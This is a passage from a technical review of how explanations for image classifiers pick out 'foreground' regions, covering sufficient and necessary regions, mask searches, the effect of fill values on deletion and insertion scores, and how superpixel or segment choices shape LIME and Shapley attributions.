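A region can be sufficient without being necessary if the rest of the image would also have been enough, and necessary without being sufficient if the model needs it together with something else. Kelly and colleagues call a region complete if it is sufficient and necessary and no smaller set within it is both.

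These definitions are of little use when the model's answer is that something is absent. If a classifier sorts brain scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", and labels a blank image "no tumour", then the empty region is the smallest sufficient region for every scan with that label. Kelly and colleagues therefore use a different method, described below, to explain negative scans.

### A photograph with two foregrounds

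An image can have several minimal sufficient regions. Suppose a photograph of a dog has four regions, and each adds a fixed number of points to the score for "dog". A region filled with grey adds nothing. The classifier outputs "dog" if the total is at least 5.

| Region | Fraction of the image | Points for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 10% | 5 |
| Body | 30% | 3 |
| Leash | 2% | 2 |
| Grass | 58% | 0 |

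The head alone reaches 5 points, so it is sufficient. The body and leash reach 5 only together, so they form a second minimal sufficient region. The two regions share no pixels. Neither is necessary, because the model still answers "dog" when only one of them is removed. A researcher who removed one region at a time and looked only at the answer would conclude that nothing in the photograph mattered.

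This photograph also has two complete regions, so requiring a complete region doesn't determine which one to choose. The head and leash together have 7 points, which makes them sufficient, and removing them leaves 3, which makes them necessary. The head and body are also sufficient and necessary, with 8 points and 2 left after removal. No smaller set within either pair is both sufficient and necessary.

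The choice of foreground affects both share and focus. If an attribution map gives each region ten units per point, the head has a share of 0.5, and so do the body and leash together. The head covers only 10% of the image, so its focus is 5, while the body and leash cover 32%, so their focus is about 1.6. The annotated dog, which includes the head and body, has a share of 0.8 and a focus of 2.

One option is to choose the region with the smallest area, which here is the head. This gives a definite result but hides the fact that the classifier would have recognised the dog without its head. Listing every minimal region would be more informative. Kelly and colleagues note that their search program, ReX, can find several explanations for one image, although they report that this did not happen in their two medical data sets.

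### Searching for the region

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has $2^{50176}$ possible regions, so every method has to search selectively.

ReX needs only the classifier's answers. It divides the image into four parts at random and classifies every combination of parts, covering the rest of the image with a fill value, usually zero. Parts that often appear in combinations that keep the original answer receive more "responsibility", a measure of their influence on the answer. ReX then splits the parts in those combinations into smaller ones and repeats the test. It runs the whole process again from other random divisions, which concentrates responsibility on particular pixels. Finally, it ranks the pixels by responsibility and uses a greedy algorithm to take a sufficient set from the ranking. The set may still contain unnecessary pixels because a greedy algorithm does not test every subset.

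*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* uses the classifier's gradients instead. Its method fixes the area of the region and looks for the best region of that size. If $\Phi(x)$ is the class score, $m$ a mask that keeps some pixels and blurs the rest, and $a$ the fraction of the image to keep, the best mask is

$$m_a=\arg\max_{m\in\mathcal M,\ \mathrm{area}(m)=a}\Phi(m\otimes x)$$

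Here $m\otimes x$ is the partly blurred image, and $\mathcal M$ contains only masks with smooth edges. The search starts with a mask that keeps everything and adjusts it in 1,600 gradient steps. To hold the area at $a$, it sorts the mask's values and penalises any departure from a list with exactly the right number of ones and zeros. The method repeats this for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and selects the smallest area that keeps the score at a chosen level $\Phi_0$:

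$$a^*=\min\{a:\Phi(m_a\otimes x)\ge\Phi_0\}$$

The resulting mask is called an extremal perturbation. In principle, no smaller mask in $\mathcal M$ keeps the score that high. But the search tries only six areas, so a result of 20% means that the true minimum is probably between 10% and 20%. This assumes that the best region of a larger area scores at least as high as the best region of a smaller area, which held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images at areas below $a^*$.

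The paper sets the level $\Phi_0$ to the score of the unaltered image, whereas ReX requires only the same answer. In the dog photograph, the head is enough for the same answer, but only the head, body and leash together keep the full score of 10. The paper's standard for "sufficient" is therefore stricter than ReX's, and the two methods could return quite different foregrounds for the same classifier even if both searches were perfect.

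The same search can find necessary regions by minimising the score of the image after the region is blurred. It can also look for regions that are both sufficient and necessary by maximising the difference between the score with only the region kept and the score with the region blurred. In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole image, while blurring about 20% lowered the score to roughly that of a completely blurred picture. In other examples, a region limited to 5% of the image contained a banjo's fretboard or an elephant's tusk, and at 20% it included more of the object.

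### Training a network to draw the region

The search for an extremal perturbation takes 9,600 gradient steps per image if it covers all six areas. Stalder and colleagues avoid this by training a second network, the Explainer, to predict the masks. It looks at an image once and returns a mask for every class. The classifier itself stays fixed. The Explainer learns by minimising a loss with four terms:

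$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_c+\lambda_e\mathcal L_e+\lambda_a\mathcal L_a+\lambda_{tv}\mathcal L_{tv}$$

$\mathcal L_c$ is the classifier's error on the masked-in region alone, so minimising it favours sufficiency. $\mathcal L_e$ is low when the classifier's probabilities on the rest of the image are nearly equal across classes, so minimising it favours necessity. $\mathcal L_a$ penalises large masks, and also masks with an area below a minimum or above a maximum. $\mathcal L_{tv}$ penalises ragged masks. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

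Stalder and colleagues tested the masks on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. On images containing a car, the classifier gave "car" an average probability of 70.5%. This fell to 62.9% when only the area inside the car mask was visible, and to about 7% with the mask for a bottle, cat, dog or person instead. They also trained the same network with an earlier loss from Dabkowski and Gal, which likewise rewards a high score inside the mask and a low one outside. On the same images, the average probability of "car" was 67.0% with this network's car masks, but still between 32% and 54% with its masks for the other four classes. Those masks were larger, so even the wrong one often left much of the car visible. A high score inside a mask is therefore weak evidence that the mask is in the right place, unless other masks of similar size give low scores.

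Training uses the true labels rather than the classifier's predictions, so the masks show what supports the correct class. This is also what supports the classifier's prediction only when the classifier is right. Stalder and colleagues accept this limitation provided the classifier performs very well on its training set.

Because the Explainer learns from many images, it may also apply patterns learned from some images to others. In one photograph, its mask for "horse" spreads to some bars below the animal, while four of the other methods highlight mainly the horse. Stalder and colleagues can't say whether the classifier had learned to associate bars with horses. Covering the bars and running the classifier again would help determine whether it made that association in this photograph.

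Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train the mask network and the classifier together. The classifier learns to handle both the whole image and a masked version. If $M$ is the mask, with values from 0 to 1, the masked version is

$$x_{\text{masked}}=M\odot x+(1-M)\odot n$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $n$ is random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the image. One penalty pushes the mask values towards a distribution with most values near 0 or 1, and others keep the mask smooth and the classifier's internal features similar for the two versions.

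The masked prediction comes from the masked image alone, so the region is sufficient for that prediction by construction. Accuracy is only slightly lower on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 70.2% and the paper's network reached 69.8% on whole images and 68.0% on masked ones. On CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, accuracy fell from 75.5% for the ordinary network to 67.0% with masks.

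However, these regions are far from minimal. Formby and colleagues found an average mask value of about 0.5 in a sample of 500 ImageNet images. On abdominal ultrasound scans, the black border was enough to satisfy the penalty, so the mask often kept the central part of the scan. They say the masks show what was sufficient for a prediction, not everything that contributed to it.

The mask network sees the whole image and trains with the classifier, so it could learn to encode the class in the shape of the mask. The classifier would then rely on that shape as well as the visible pixels. The method also needs a classifier that has learned to cope with noise-filled images, so it can't be used to explain an existing classifier without retraining it.

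### Editing only the foreground

A counterfactual explanation shows how an image would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses "foreground" for the minimal region that needs to change. Its method, ECED, repaints that region and is designed to leave the rest of the image unchanged.

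ECED finds the region by computing a Score-CAM map for the original class and keeping the pixels above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An image-generating model then repaints those pixels to resemble the target class, guided by the classifier's gradients, which ECED sets to zero outside the region. In one example, a young cougar's face acquires a cheetah's stripes and spots while the grass and rocks stay the same. Across three pairs of ImageNet classes and two classifiers, 98% to 100% of the edited images received the target label.

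The success of the edit shows that the ECED foreground, a thresholded attribution map, was large enough to work with, but not that it was minimal. Luu and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.7 on 100 images, which gives a smaller region inside the first, and 95 of the edited images still received the target label. For most of those images, the region at 0.5 was larger than the edit required. Editing a region also differs from removing it, because painting a cheetah's face onto a cougar can change the label even if the classifier would still have labeled the image "cougar" with the face covered.

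For a scan the classifier calls healthy, Kelly and colleagues find the most similar scan that it calls diseased and look up the sufficient or complete region that ReX found there through testing. They place a small rectangle at the corresponding position on the healthy scan and move its pixels step by step towards values from that region. If the classifier's answer does not change before the scan becomes too different from the original, they try a larger rectangle.

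With complete regions, this changed the answer for 85% of 560 brain scans within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, and for 67% of 277 photographs of skin lesions within a distance of 0.48. Two methods based on image generators also changed many answers, but they usually altered the image more. Kelly and colleagues do not require the edit to look like disease, because they want to examine the classifier, not the patient. The rectangle shows a change that would have been enough to change the answer, but not which pixels the "healthy" answer depended on.

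### What replaces the removed pixels

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so every test of this kind has to fill in the removed pixels, and the choice of fill can change the result. Suppose the researcher blurs the removed parts of the dog photograph instead of making them grey. A blurred head still adds 1 point and a blurred body 2, while a blurred leash and blurred grass add nothing. If only the leash stays sharp, the total is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 and the answer is "dog". The leash, which covers 2% of the image, is now a sufficient region because the blurred dog adds the other 3 points.

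Deletion and insertion scores make it possible to measure the effect of the fill on many images. Both start from an attribution map that ranks the pixels. For deletion, the researcher replaces the pixels with the fill, highest-ranked first, and records the class probability after each step. For insertion, the researcher starts with the fill and restores the pixels in the same order. If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, $N$ the number of pixels and $p$ the probability of the class, then

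$$\text{deletion}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}p\big(x_{\bar T_k}\big),\qquad \text{insertion}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}p\big(x_{T_k}\big)$$

A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Deletion in effect tests how necessary the top-ranked pixels are at every region size, and insertion tests how sufficient they are.

In the grey-filled dog example, suppose totals of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 points correspond to probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. For simplicity, each region counts as one step. If the map ranks the head first, then the body, leash and grass, deletion gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.25. Insertion gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, an average of 0.80. A map with the opposite order would average 0.60 for deletion and 0.45 for insertion.

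*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) reports deletion and insertion scores for a vision transformer on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, computed with three fills. The paper's own method, AHA, is a network trained to produce maps that do well on both scores, and its refined version takes three more gradient steps on each test image. MDA, an earlier method, optimises the scores separately for every image. The table shows five of the ten entries in the paper's comparison.

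| Method | Deletion: black | Deletion: mean colour | Deletion: blur | Insertion: black | Insertion: mean colour | Insertion: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 | 0.280 | 0.323 | 0.456 | 0.488 | 0.550 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.175 | 0.227 | 0.506 | 0.543 | 0.614 |
| MDA | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.192 | 0.577 | 0.601 | 0.656 |
| AHA | 0.120 | 0.133 | 0.162 | 0.569 | 0.599 | 0.666 |
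| AHA, refined | 0.108 | 0.118 | 0.139 | 0.601 | 0.636 | 0.710 |

Blur gives the highest scores on both measures for every method, presumably because a blurred image still contains some evidence for the class. The effect is large enough to make comparisons between studies misleading. Integrated Gradients ranked ninth of the ten methods on insertion with every fill, yet it scored higher with blur than the best method did with black.

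The order of the entries is much more stable when all of them are scored with the same fill. Ranked by insertion minus deletion, the ten entries come in the same order with all three fills. On insertion alone, MDA is ahead of unrefined AHA with black and mean colour but behind it with blur. These results suggest that a researcher can compare methods using any of the three fills, as long as it is the same one throughout. Choosing a foreground, however, depends on whether the same pixels would form a sufficient region with each fill, and the results don't show that.

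Even the ranking of methods can change when the removed pixels are filled in a less simple way. On a subset of 5,000 images, Schinagl and colleagues followed MDA's own procedure, with black for deletion and blur for insertion. MDA had a difference of 0.624, against 0.565 for TIS, a method that removes sets of patches from a transformer's input. They then used ROAD, a test that estimates the missing pixels by noisy linear imputation, so that the shape of the removed region reveals less. On ROAD, TIS scored 0.543 and MDA 0.498. ROAD also differs from the first test in other ways, so the fill may not explain the whole reversal. But MDA optimises for deletion and insertion, so some of its advantage may be specific to those tests.

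Black, grey and blurred patches are all unlike ordinary photographs, which is why Formby and colleagues match their noise to each image. Content from an image generator would look more natural, but it would bring in a second model, whose behaviour is hard to tell from the classifier's. Kelly and colleagues make this objection to generated counterfactuals, and it applies to fills too. A generator filling a boat-shaped hole in a harbour scene may well draw another boat, and the original boat would then seem unnecessary to the classifier's decision.

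A researcher can guard against the worst cases by requiring a region to be sufficient with several fills. In the dog photograph, this rules out the leash, which isn't sufficient with the grey fill. But the head is sufficient with both fills, and so are the body and leash together, so the foreground still isn't unique.

### Regions that are tiny or unreadable

A search guided only by the model's output may return scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* describes this problem in earlier work, where searches for small changes with a large effect usually found patterns that exploit weaknesses of the network. Such patterns reveal little about how the network handles ordinary photographs. Schinagl and colleagues expected the same problem if they trained AHA on single pixels.

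The usual remedy is to restrict the search. Extremal perturbations must have smooth edges, ReX gradually divides blocks into smaller ones, and AHA learns from square regions of varying size. Stalder and colleagues set a minimum area. These restrictions make the regions easier to read, but they also build in an assumption about what a foreground looks like. If a classifier relied on a fine texture spread over the whole picture, no compact region would be sufficient. Formby and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties suit tasks with distinct objects better than tasks that depend on texture or diffuse patterns.

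A supporter of this view can also reply that an unreadable region may be an accurate finding. Kelly and colleagues argue that if a small change with no resemblance to disease turns "healthy" into "diseased", an audit of the classifier should expose it. This is a good reason not to discard a tiny region just because it looks wrong. The argument is weaker when the region works with only one fill, because the model's output may depend on the fill as much as on the pixels that remain.

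## How dividing the image into regions changes the explanation

Researchers usually apply a foreground definition to an existing map, to score it or tidy it. Some explanation methods, however, need the image divided into regions before they can compute a map. They give each region a single value, so nothing smaller than a region can stand out. Researchers disagree about whether the division largely determines the result.

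### Switching regions on and off

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known of these methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It divides the image into $d$ superpixels and makes many copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out. Write $z_i=1$ if superpixel $i$ is visible in copy $z$ and 0 if it is grey. The classifier gives each copy a class probability $f(z)$, and LIME fits a linear model to these probabilities:

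$$g(z)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i z_i,\qquad \min_{b,w}\ \sum_{z}\pi(z)\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$D$ is the distance between the copy and the original image $x$, so copies with most of the image intact count for more, and $\sigma$ sets how much more. The weight $w_i$ is the attribution of superpixel $i$, and every pixel in it receives that value. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies.

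Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are regions, and $v(S)$ is the class score when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. If $\mathcal B$ is the set of all $M$ regions, the value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\mathcal B\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what region $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$ when all the regions appear in random order. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) lists four conditions that only this formula satisfies. The values add up to the full change in output, a region that never changes the output gets zero, two interchangeable regions get the same value, and the values are linear in $v$. These conditions do not specify how to choose the regions.

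With 50 regions, there are about $10^{15}$ sets to test. KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, samples some of them and fits a linear model like LIME's, weighting the sampled sets so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values.

### Merging a horse with its shadow

Suppose a photograph shows a horse, its shadow and a source tag, and the rest of the picture has no effect on the model's score for "horse". The horse adds 2 points to the score and the tag adds 5. The shadow adds 4, but only when the horse is also visible.

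| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Horse | 2 |
| Shadow | 0 |
| Tag | 5 |
| Horse and shadow | 6 |
| Horse and tag | 7 |
| Shadow and tag | 5 |
| All three | 11 |

With three players, the fractions in the formula are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. The horse adds 2 to nothing, 6 to the shadow, 2 to the tag and 6 to both, so its value is

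$$\phi_{\text{horse}}=\tfrac13\cdot2+\tfrac16\cdot6+\tfrac16\cdot2+\tfrac13\cdot6=4$$

The same calculation gives the shadow a value of 2 and the tag 5, so the tag ranks first. But a superpixel algorithm may well put a dark horse and its shadow into one region. That region adds 6 whether or not the tag is visible, so its value is 6. The tag's value is still 5, so the region with the horse and its shadow now ranks first. A reader of the first explanation would worry about the tag more than a reader of the second, although the classifier and the formula are the same.

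LIME gives these values if it weights every combination equally. If $\sigma$ is so small that only copies with one region missing matter, the horse gets 6, the tag 5 and the shadow 4, so the horse ranks first even without the merger. The ranking can therefore depend on LIME's settings as well as on how the image is divided.

The horse's share of the attribution also depends on how the researcher assigns each region's Shapley value to its pixels. Suppose the horse covers 30% of the picture, the shadow 10% and the tag 1%. If every pixel receives the full value of its region, as in a LIME heatmap, the horse has 83% of the total. If the researcher divides each region's value among its pixels, the horse has 4/11, or 36%.

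### Comparing the regions with a known answer

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tested four superpixel algorithms on microscope images of blood cells. Quickshift, LIME's default, moves each pixel towards a denser cluster of similar pixels. Felzenszwalb's algorithm joins neighbouring pixels that differ little. SLIC clusters pixels by colour and position, and Compact-Watershed floods a map of the image's edges from chosen starting points. The classifier, a ResNet50, detected malaria with 96.4% accuracy. The table gives the mean IoU between LIME's top region and the hand-marked sign of infection for 85 infected cells that the model classified correctly.

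| Superpixels | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

Tuning Quickshift raised its score by 0.37, three times the gap between the best and worst tuned algorithms. In this test, an algorithm's settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. But Schallner and colleagues tuned every algorithm to maximise the same IoU, so the scores partly measure how well a superpixel can be made to fit a parasite, and they don't show that the network relied on the marked area. Schallner and colleagues also warn that Compact-Watershed's small, even regions may suit large, irregular features less well.

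In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a network by hand so that they would know what it uses. The network names the most common colour among the patches in an image with a plain background. They set its weights so that it counts the pixels of each colour, and every patch pixel matters equally. They could not have known what the network uses from designing the images alone, because in another of their experiments a trained network reached 100% accuracy without using the central objects it was meant to use.

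With $a_p$ for the attribution of pixel $p$, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $g_p=1$ for patch pixels and 0 for the rest, they compute

$$P=\frac{\sum_p|a_p g_p|}{\sum_p|a_p|},\qquad R=\frac{\sum_p|a_p g_p|}{\sum_p|g_p|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The precision $P$ is the attribution share computed with absolute values, and the recall $R$ measures how fully the map covers the patches. A method passes if its $F_1$ reaches a chosen threshold. LIME failed at a threshold of 0.5 with Felzenszwalb segments and at 0.6 with Quickshift segments, but passed at both thresholds with SAM segments.

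For example, a patch might have 100 pixels, and a map might give one region the value 1 and everything else 0. If the region is exactly the patch, $F_1$ is 1. If the region contains the patch and 150 background pixels, $P$ is 0.4 and $R$ is 1, so $F_1$ is 0.57, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.6. With 300 background pixels, $F_1$ is 0.4, and the method fails at both thresholds even though it has found the right region.

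This is the best evidence that regions alone can make an explanation inaccurate, because the correct answer is certain. It also suits SAM unusually well, because the network's evidence consists of whole patches with sharp edges, the kind of thing SAM segments. If the network had used only the pixels along the left side of each patch, a segment covering the whole patch would have been too big.

Felzenszwalb's segments were far better than default Quickshift's in the study of blood cells, but worse in the study of coloured patches. A researcher therefore can't pick a superpixel algorithm from a general ranking.

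### Regions, formulas and fills

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared how much the regions matter with how much the formula that turns the classifier's outputs into attributions matters. They combined the parts of several methods in more than 300 ways and tested the combinations on 1,000 ImageNet images and three convolutional networks, running the classifiers nearly a billion times. The regions were either the squares of a 7 by 7 grid or about 49 SLIC superpixels. Besides LIME and SHAP, the formulas included PDA, which uses the average fall in output when a region is hidden, and RISE, which uses the average output when it is visible.

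They also smoothed the edges of the hidden regions, so that each region $s$ has a mask $M_s^p$ that fades towards its border. Each pixel can then take a weighted average of the values $w_s$ of nearby regions:

$$w_p=\frac{\sum_s w_s M_s^p}{\sum_s M_s^p}$$

A pixel on the border between a region worth 4 and one worth 2 gets 3 if both masks have the same value there. The score in the table is insertion minus deletion, in percentage points, averaged over several ways of sampling the hidden regions.

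| Formula | Grid, per region | Grid, per pixel | SLIC, per region | SLIC, per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDA | 14.9 | 16.5 | 17.1 | 17.6 |
| LIME | 15.0 | 16.8 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| SHAP | 14.6 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| RISE | 15.8 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 18.8 |

Within any column the formulas differ by at most 1.3 points. Replacing the grid with SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points when each region has one value, so the conclusion about regions holds. Smoothing adds 1.6 to 2.1 points on a grid but only 0.5 to 0.8 on SLIC superpixels, which is less than the difference between the best and worst formulas, so the conclusion about smoothing depends on the regions.

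The number of altered copies had a larger effect than any of these choices. RISE's score rose from 16.0 with 50 random copies to 25.6 with several thousand. The formula also had a large effect with 50 copies, where LIME and SHAP scored 6.8 while PDA and RISE scored 16.0. A likely reason is that a linear model with 49 regions and a constant has 50 unknowns, which 50 random copies barely determine.

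Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, keep the Shapley formula and change the players. Their regions are connected areas that are lighter or darker than some grey level, with any holes filled in. Such shapes can lie inside one another. MorphoSHAP discards a shape if it overlaps too much with those already chosen, labels the rest by size and geometry ("large elongated structure", for instance) and estimates their values with KernelSHAP. On ImageNet, averaged over three classifiers, KernelSHAP had these scores with different regions:

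| Players | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level brightness threshold | 0.406 | 0.553 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.223 | 0.736 |
| MorphoSHAP's shapes | 0.126 | 0.876 |

The test favours large regions, so the differences are less decisive than they look. Prabhakaran and colleagues insert and delete whole shapes, and each shape counts as one step whatever its size. If the first of ten shapes covers 60% of the picture, inserting it restores 60% of the pixels in one step, while a method scored in ten equal steps would restore only 10%. A large first shape improves both scores, because removing it also destroys most of the evidence at once. It is unclear how much of MorphoSHAP's lead comes from this effect.

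The fill for hidden regions matters as well. Prabhakaran and colleagues tried six fills on 200 photographs and satellite images:

| Fill | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour of the image | 0.882 | 0.252 | 0.630 |
| Grey | 0.875 | 0.244 | 0.631 |
| Random noise | 0.852 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| White | 0.839 | 0.186 | 0.653 |
| Blur | 0.822 | 0.192 | 0.630 |
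| Black | 0.786 | 0.337 | 0.449 |

They describe the method as highly robust to the fill. That is fair for five of the six fills, whose differences between insertion and deletion are almost equal. Black is the exception, mainly because of the satellite images. Changing the fill from grey to black lowered the insertion score by 0.089. For comparison, MorphoSHAP's shapes and SLIC superpixels differ by 0.140 on ImageNet alone.

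*LCE* (2024), a study of ultrasound scans, found a more extreme case, in which the classifier gave a completely black image a 96% probability of being benign. Shapley values add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the whole image and its output for the empty one, which here is black. For a scan with a 99% probability of being benign, the values for all the regions would therefore total only 3 percentage points, even if the classifier had relied heavily on the lesion.

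The insertion score itself may also be unreliable. In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by how well they matched the known answer and compared this ranking with the one from insertion. The rank correlation was 0.42, and it fell to 0.02 when the network reacted unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. The correlations for deletion were higher, at 0.61 and 0.47. Both large comparisons of regions therefore use a measure that may favour the wrong method, although Pihlgren and Främling's use of the difference between the two scores should help somewhat.

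### Documents and the number of regions

Scanned documents are difficult for superpixels because the important content is mostly small black text on white. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a ResNet-50's classification of invoices, budgets and forms. They compared superpixels with boxes that text-recognition software draws around the text, with plain grids, and with combinations of the two. In the table, agreement is the rank correlation between repeated runs of LIME on the same page, and fit is $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in the classifier's outputs that LIME's linear model reproduces.

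| Regions | Agreement | Fit | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

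Telnoff and colleagues credit the better results to regions that follow the structure of the document, but the number of regions better explains the agreement between runs. A grid of 16 rectangles that ignores the text has the highest agreement, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes lowers agreement below SLIC's. With fewer regions, the linear model has fewer unknowns, so it needs fewer altered copies of the image to produce stable results.

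The insertion score of 0.764 for text boxes also needs careful interpretation. Treating the rest of the page as one extra region cut it to 0.179 and raised the deletion score from 0.031 to 0.359. With text boxes only, the margins and spaces probably stay visible throughout the test, so the classifier's input always resembles a page. Adding the extra region allows the test to black out those areas too.

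The strongest result concerns the identification codes that appear on many documents in this data set and reveal their class. Earlier studies found that covering these codes reduces classifiers' accuracy. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. A researcher using the superpixels would have missed the shortcut on most of those 15 pages.

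Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to superpixels that merge the code with the surrounding paper and so dilute its importance. That would be right for a heatmap that divides each value by area, but LIME ranks regions by their weights, so a region containing the code and some blank paper should keep the code's full weight if the paper has no effect. It seems more likely that SLIC split some codes, so that hiding one piece left a readable part visible, or that the linear model fit too poorly, at only 0.218, to rank anything small.

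### Regions in the shape of objects

Whole objects are an attractive choice of region. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun et al., 2023) computes Shapley values for segments produced by SAM, so the reader sees a score for "the dog" and one for "the sofa" instead of scores for many small patches of fur and fabric. There are also fewer segments than pixels or fine superpixels, so the calculation needs fewer runs of the classifier. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets the user select regions by hand, partly because automatic superpixels may follow noise or split a partly hidden object.

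People seem to find larger, coherent shapes easier to read. Prabhakaran and colleagues showed 43 participants heatmaps from four methods and asked which gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. They chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. But when participants had to name an object from the highlighted part alone, they were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. Neither task tests whether the classifier used the highlighted shape.

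SAM segments have a drawback as players. *ShapBPT* (2026) points out that they often overlap, and that Explain Any Concept treats them as independent. Suppose SAM returns one segment for a whole dog and another for its head, and the head provides all 6 points of the "dog" score. If a pixel is visible whenever any segment containing it is switched on, the score is 6 with either segment or both, so each segment gets a Shapley value of 3. A map that adds up the values at each pixel then gives 6 to head pixels and 3 to the dog's other pixels, although those contributed nothing. With separate regions for the head and the rest of the body, the values would have been 6 and 0. MorphoSHAP uses the same visibility rule and also adds up the values, so its nested shapes can have the same problem.

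A more basic objection is that object-shaped regions can't separate the features of a single object. Like an annotation of the whole object, they can't show whether the classifier used a sheep's wool or its outline. Evidence outside the regions can also be missed entirely. MorphoSHAP never hides pixels that belong to no shape, so those pixels get no attribution, however much the classifier relies on them.

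Taking the regions and the foreground from the same SAM masks makes some tests of localisation circular. No region crosses the edge of the foreground, so the map will follow the object's outline exactly even if the classifier used only one ear. A superpixel map that spills over the edge would score worse on the same classifier, perhaps because it came closer to a contour the classifier used.

For these reasons, object-shaped regions work best for questions about whole objects, such as whether a classifier relied on the dog or the sofa. To find out which parts of the dog it used, the researcher has to divide that region further. *ShapBPT* does this with a tree of nested regions that it refines step by step, whereas *Explain Any Concept* runs once on its initial segments. Refinement can't help when the evidence isn't in any particular part of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example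 of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a decision that no selection of superpixels can explain.

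## Whether attribution on the object shows that the model used it

A low attribution share may mean that the map is wrong, that the classifier relied on the background, or that the foreground was poorly chosen, for example with a mask that leaves out a second dog. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the share alone can't show which one applies.

A high share is ambiguous too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes plausibility (agreement with human annotations) from faithfulness (agreement with the model's behaviour), and notes that a map with a perfect IoU can still be unfaithful. If a dog adds 3 points to a "dog" score of 10 and the sofa it lies on adds 7, a faithful map has a share of 0.3 on the dog. A method that highlights the most prominent object in any picture might have a share of 0.9 and so score higher on overlap, even though it is wrong about this classifier.

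The attribution method's settings can also cause a mismatch. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, smooth their masks to keep the search from exploiting the classifier's weaknesses. In one photograph, strong smoothing pushed the map into a corner. The region still included enough of a dog's head for the classifier to recognise it, but the highest point of the map was in front of the dog's nose.

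Ablation can separate some of these causes if the researcher tests both the foreground and the region that the map highlights. Replacing any part of an image may disturb a model, so the test needs a control region $C$ of the same size elsewhere in the image. If $x_{\bar R}$ is the image with region $R$ replaced, the effect of $R$ beyond the control is

$$E(R)=|f(x)-f(x_{\bar R})|-|f(x)-f(x_{\bar C})|$$

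If replacing the dog lowers the score by 8 points and replacing an equal area of wall lowers it by 5, the dog's effect is 3. There are four possible results:

| Foreground has an effect | Highlighted region has an effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the foreground, and the map has found evidence the model uses |
| Yes | No | The map has missed evidence in the foreground |
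| No | Yes | The model uses something outside the foreground, and the map has found it |
| No | No | The evidence is spread out or duplicated, or the test is too weak |

High overlap supports a claim about the model only in the first row. In the third row, low overlap is a correct finding. The last row doesn't show that the model ignores the foreground, because another region sufficient for the decision may remain.

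### Heart ultrasound

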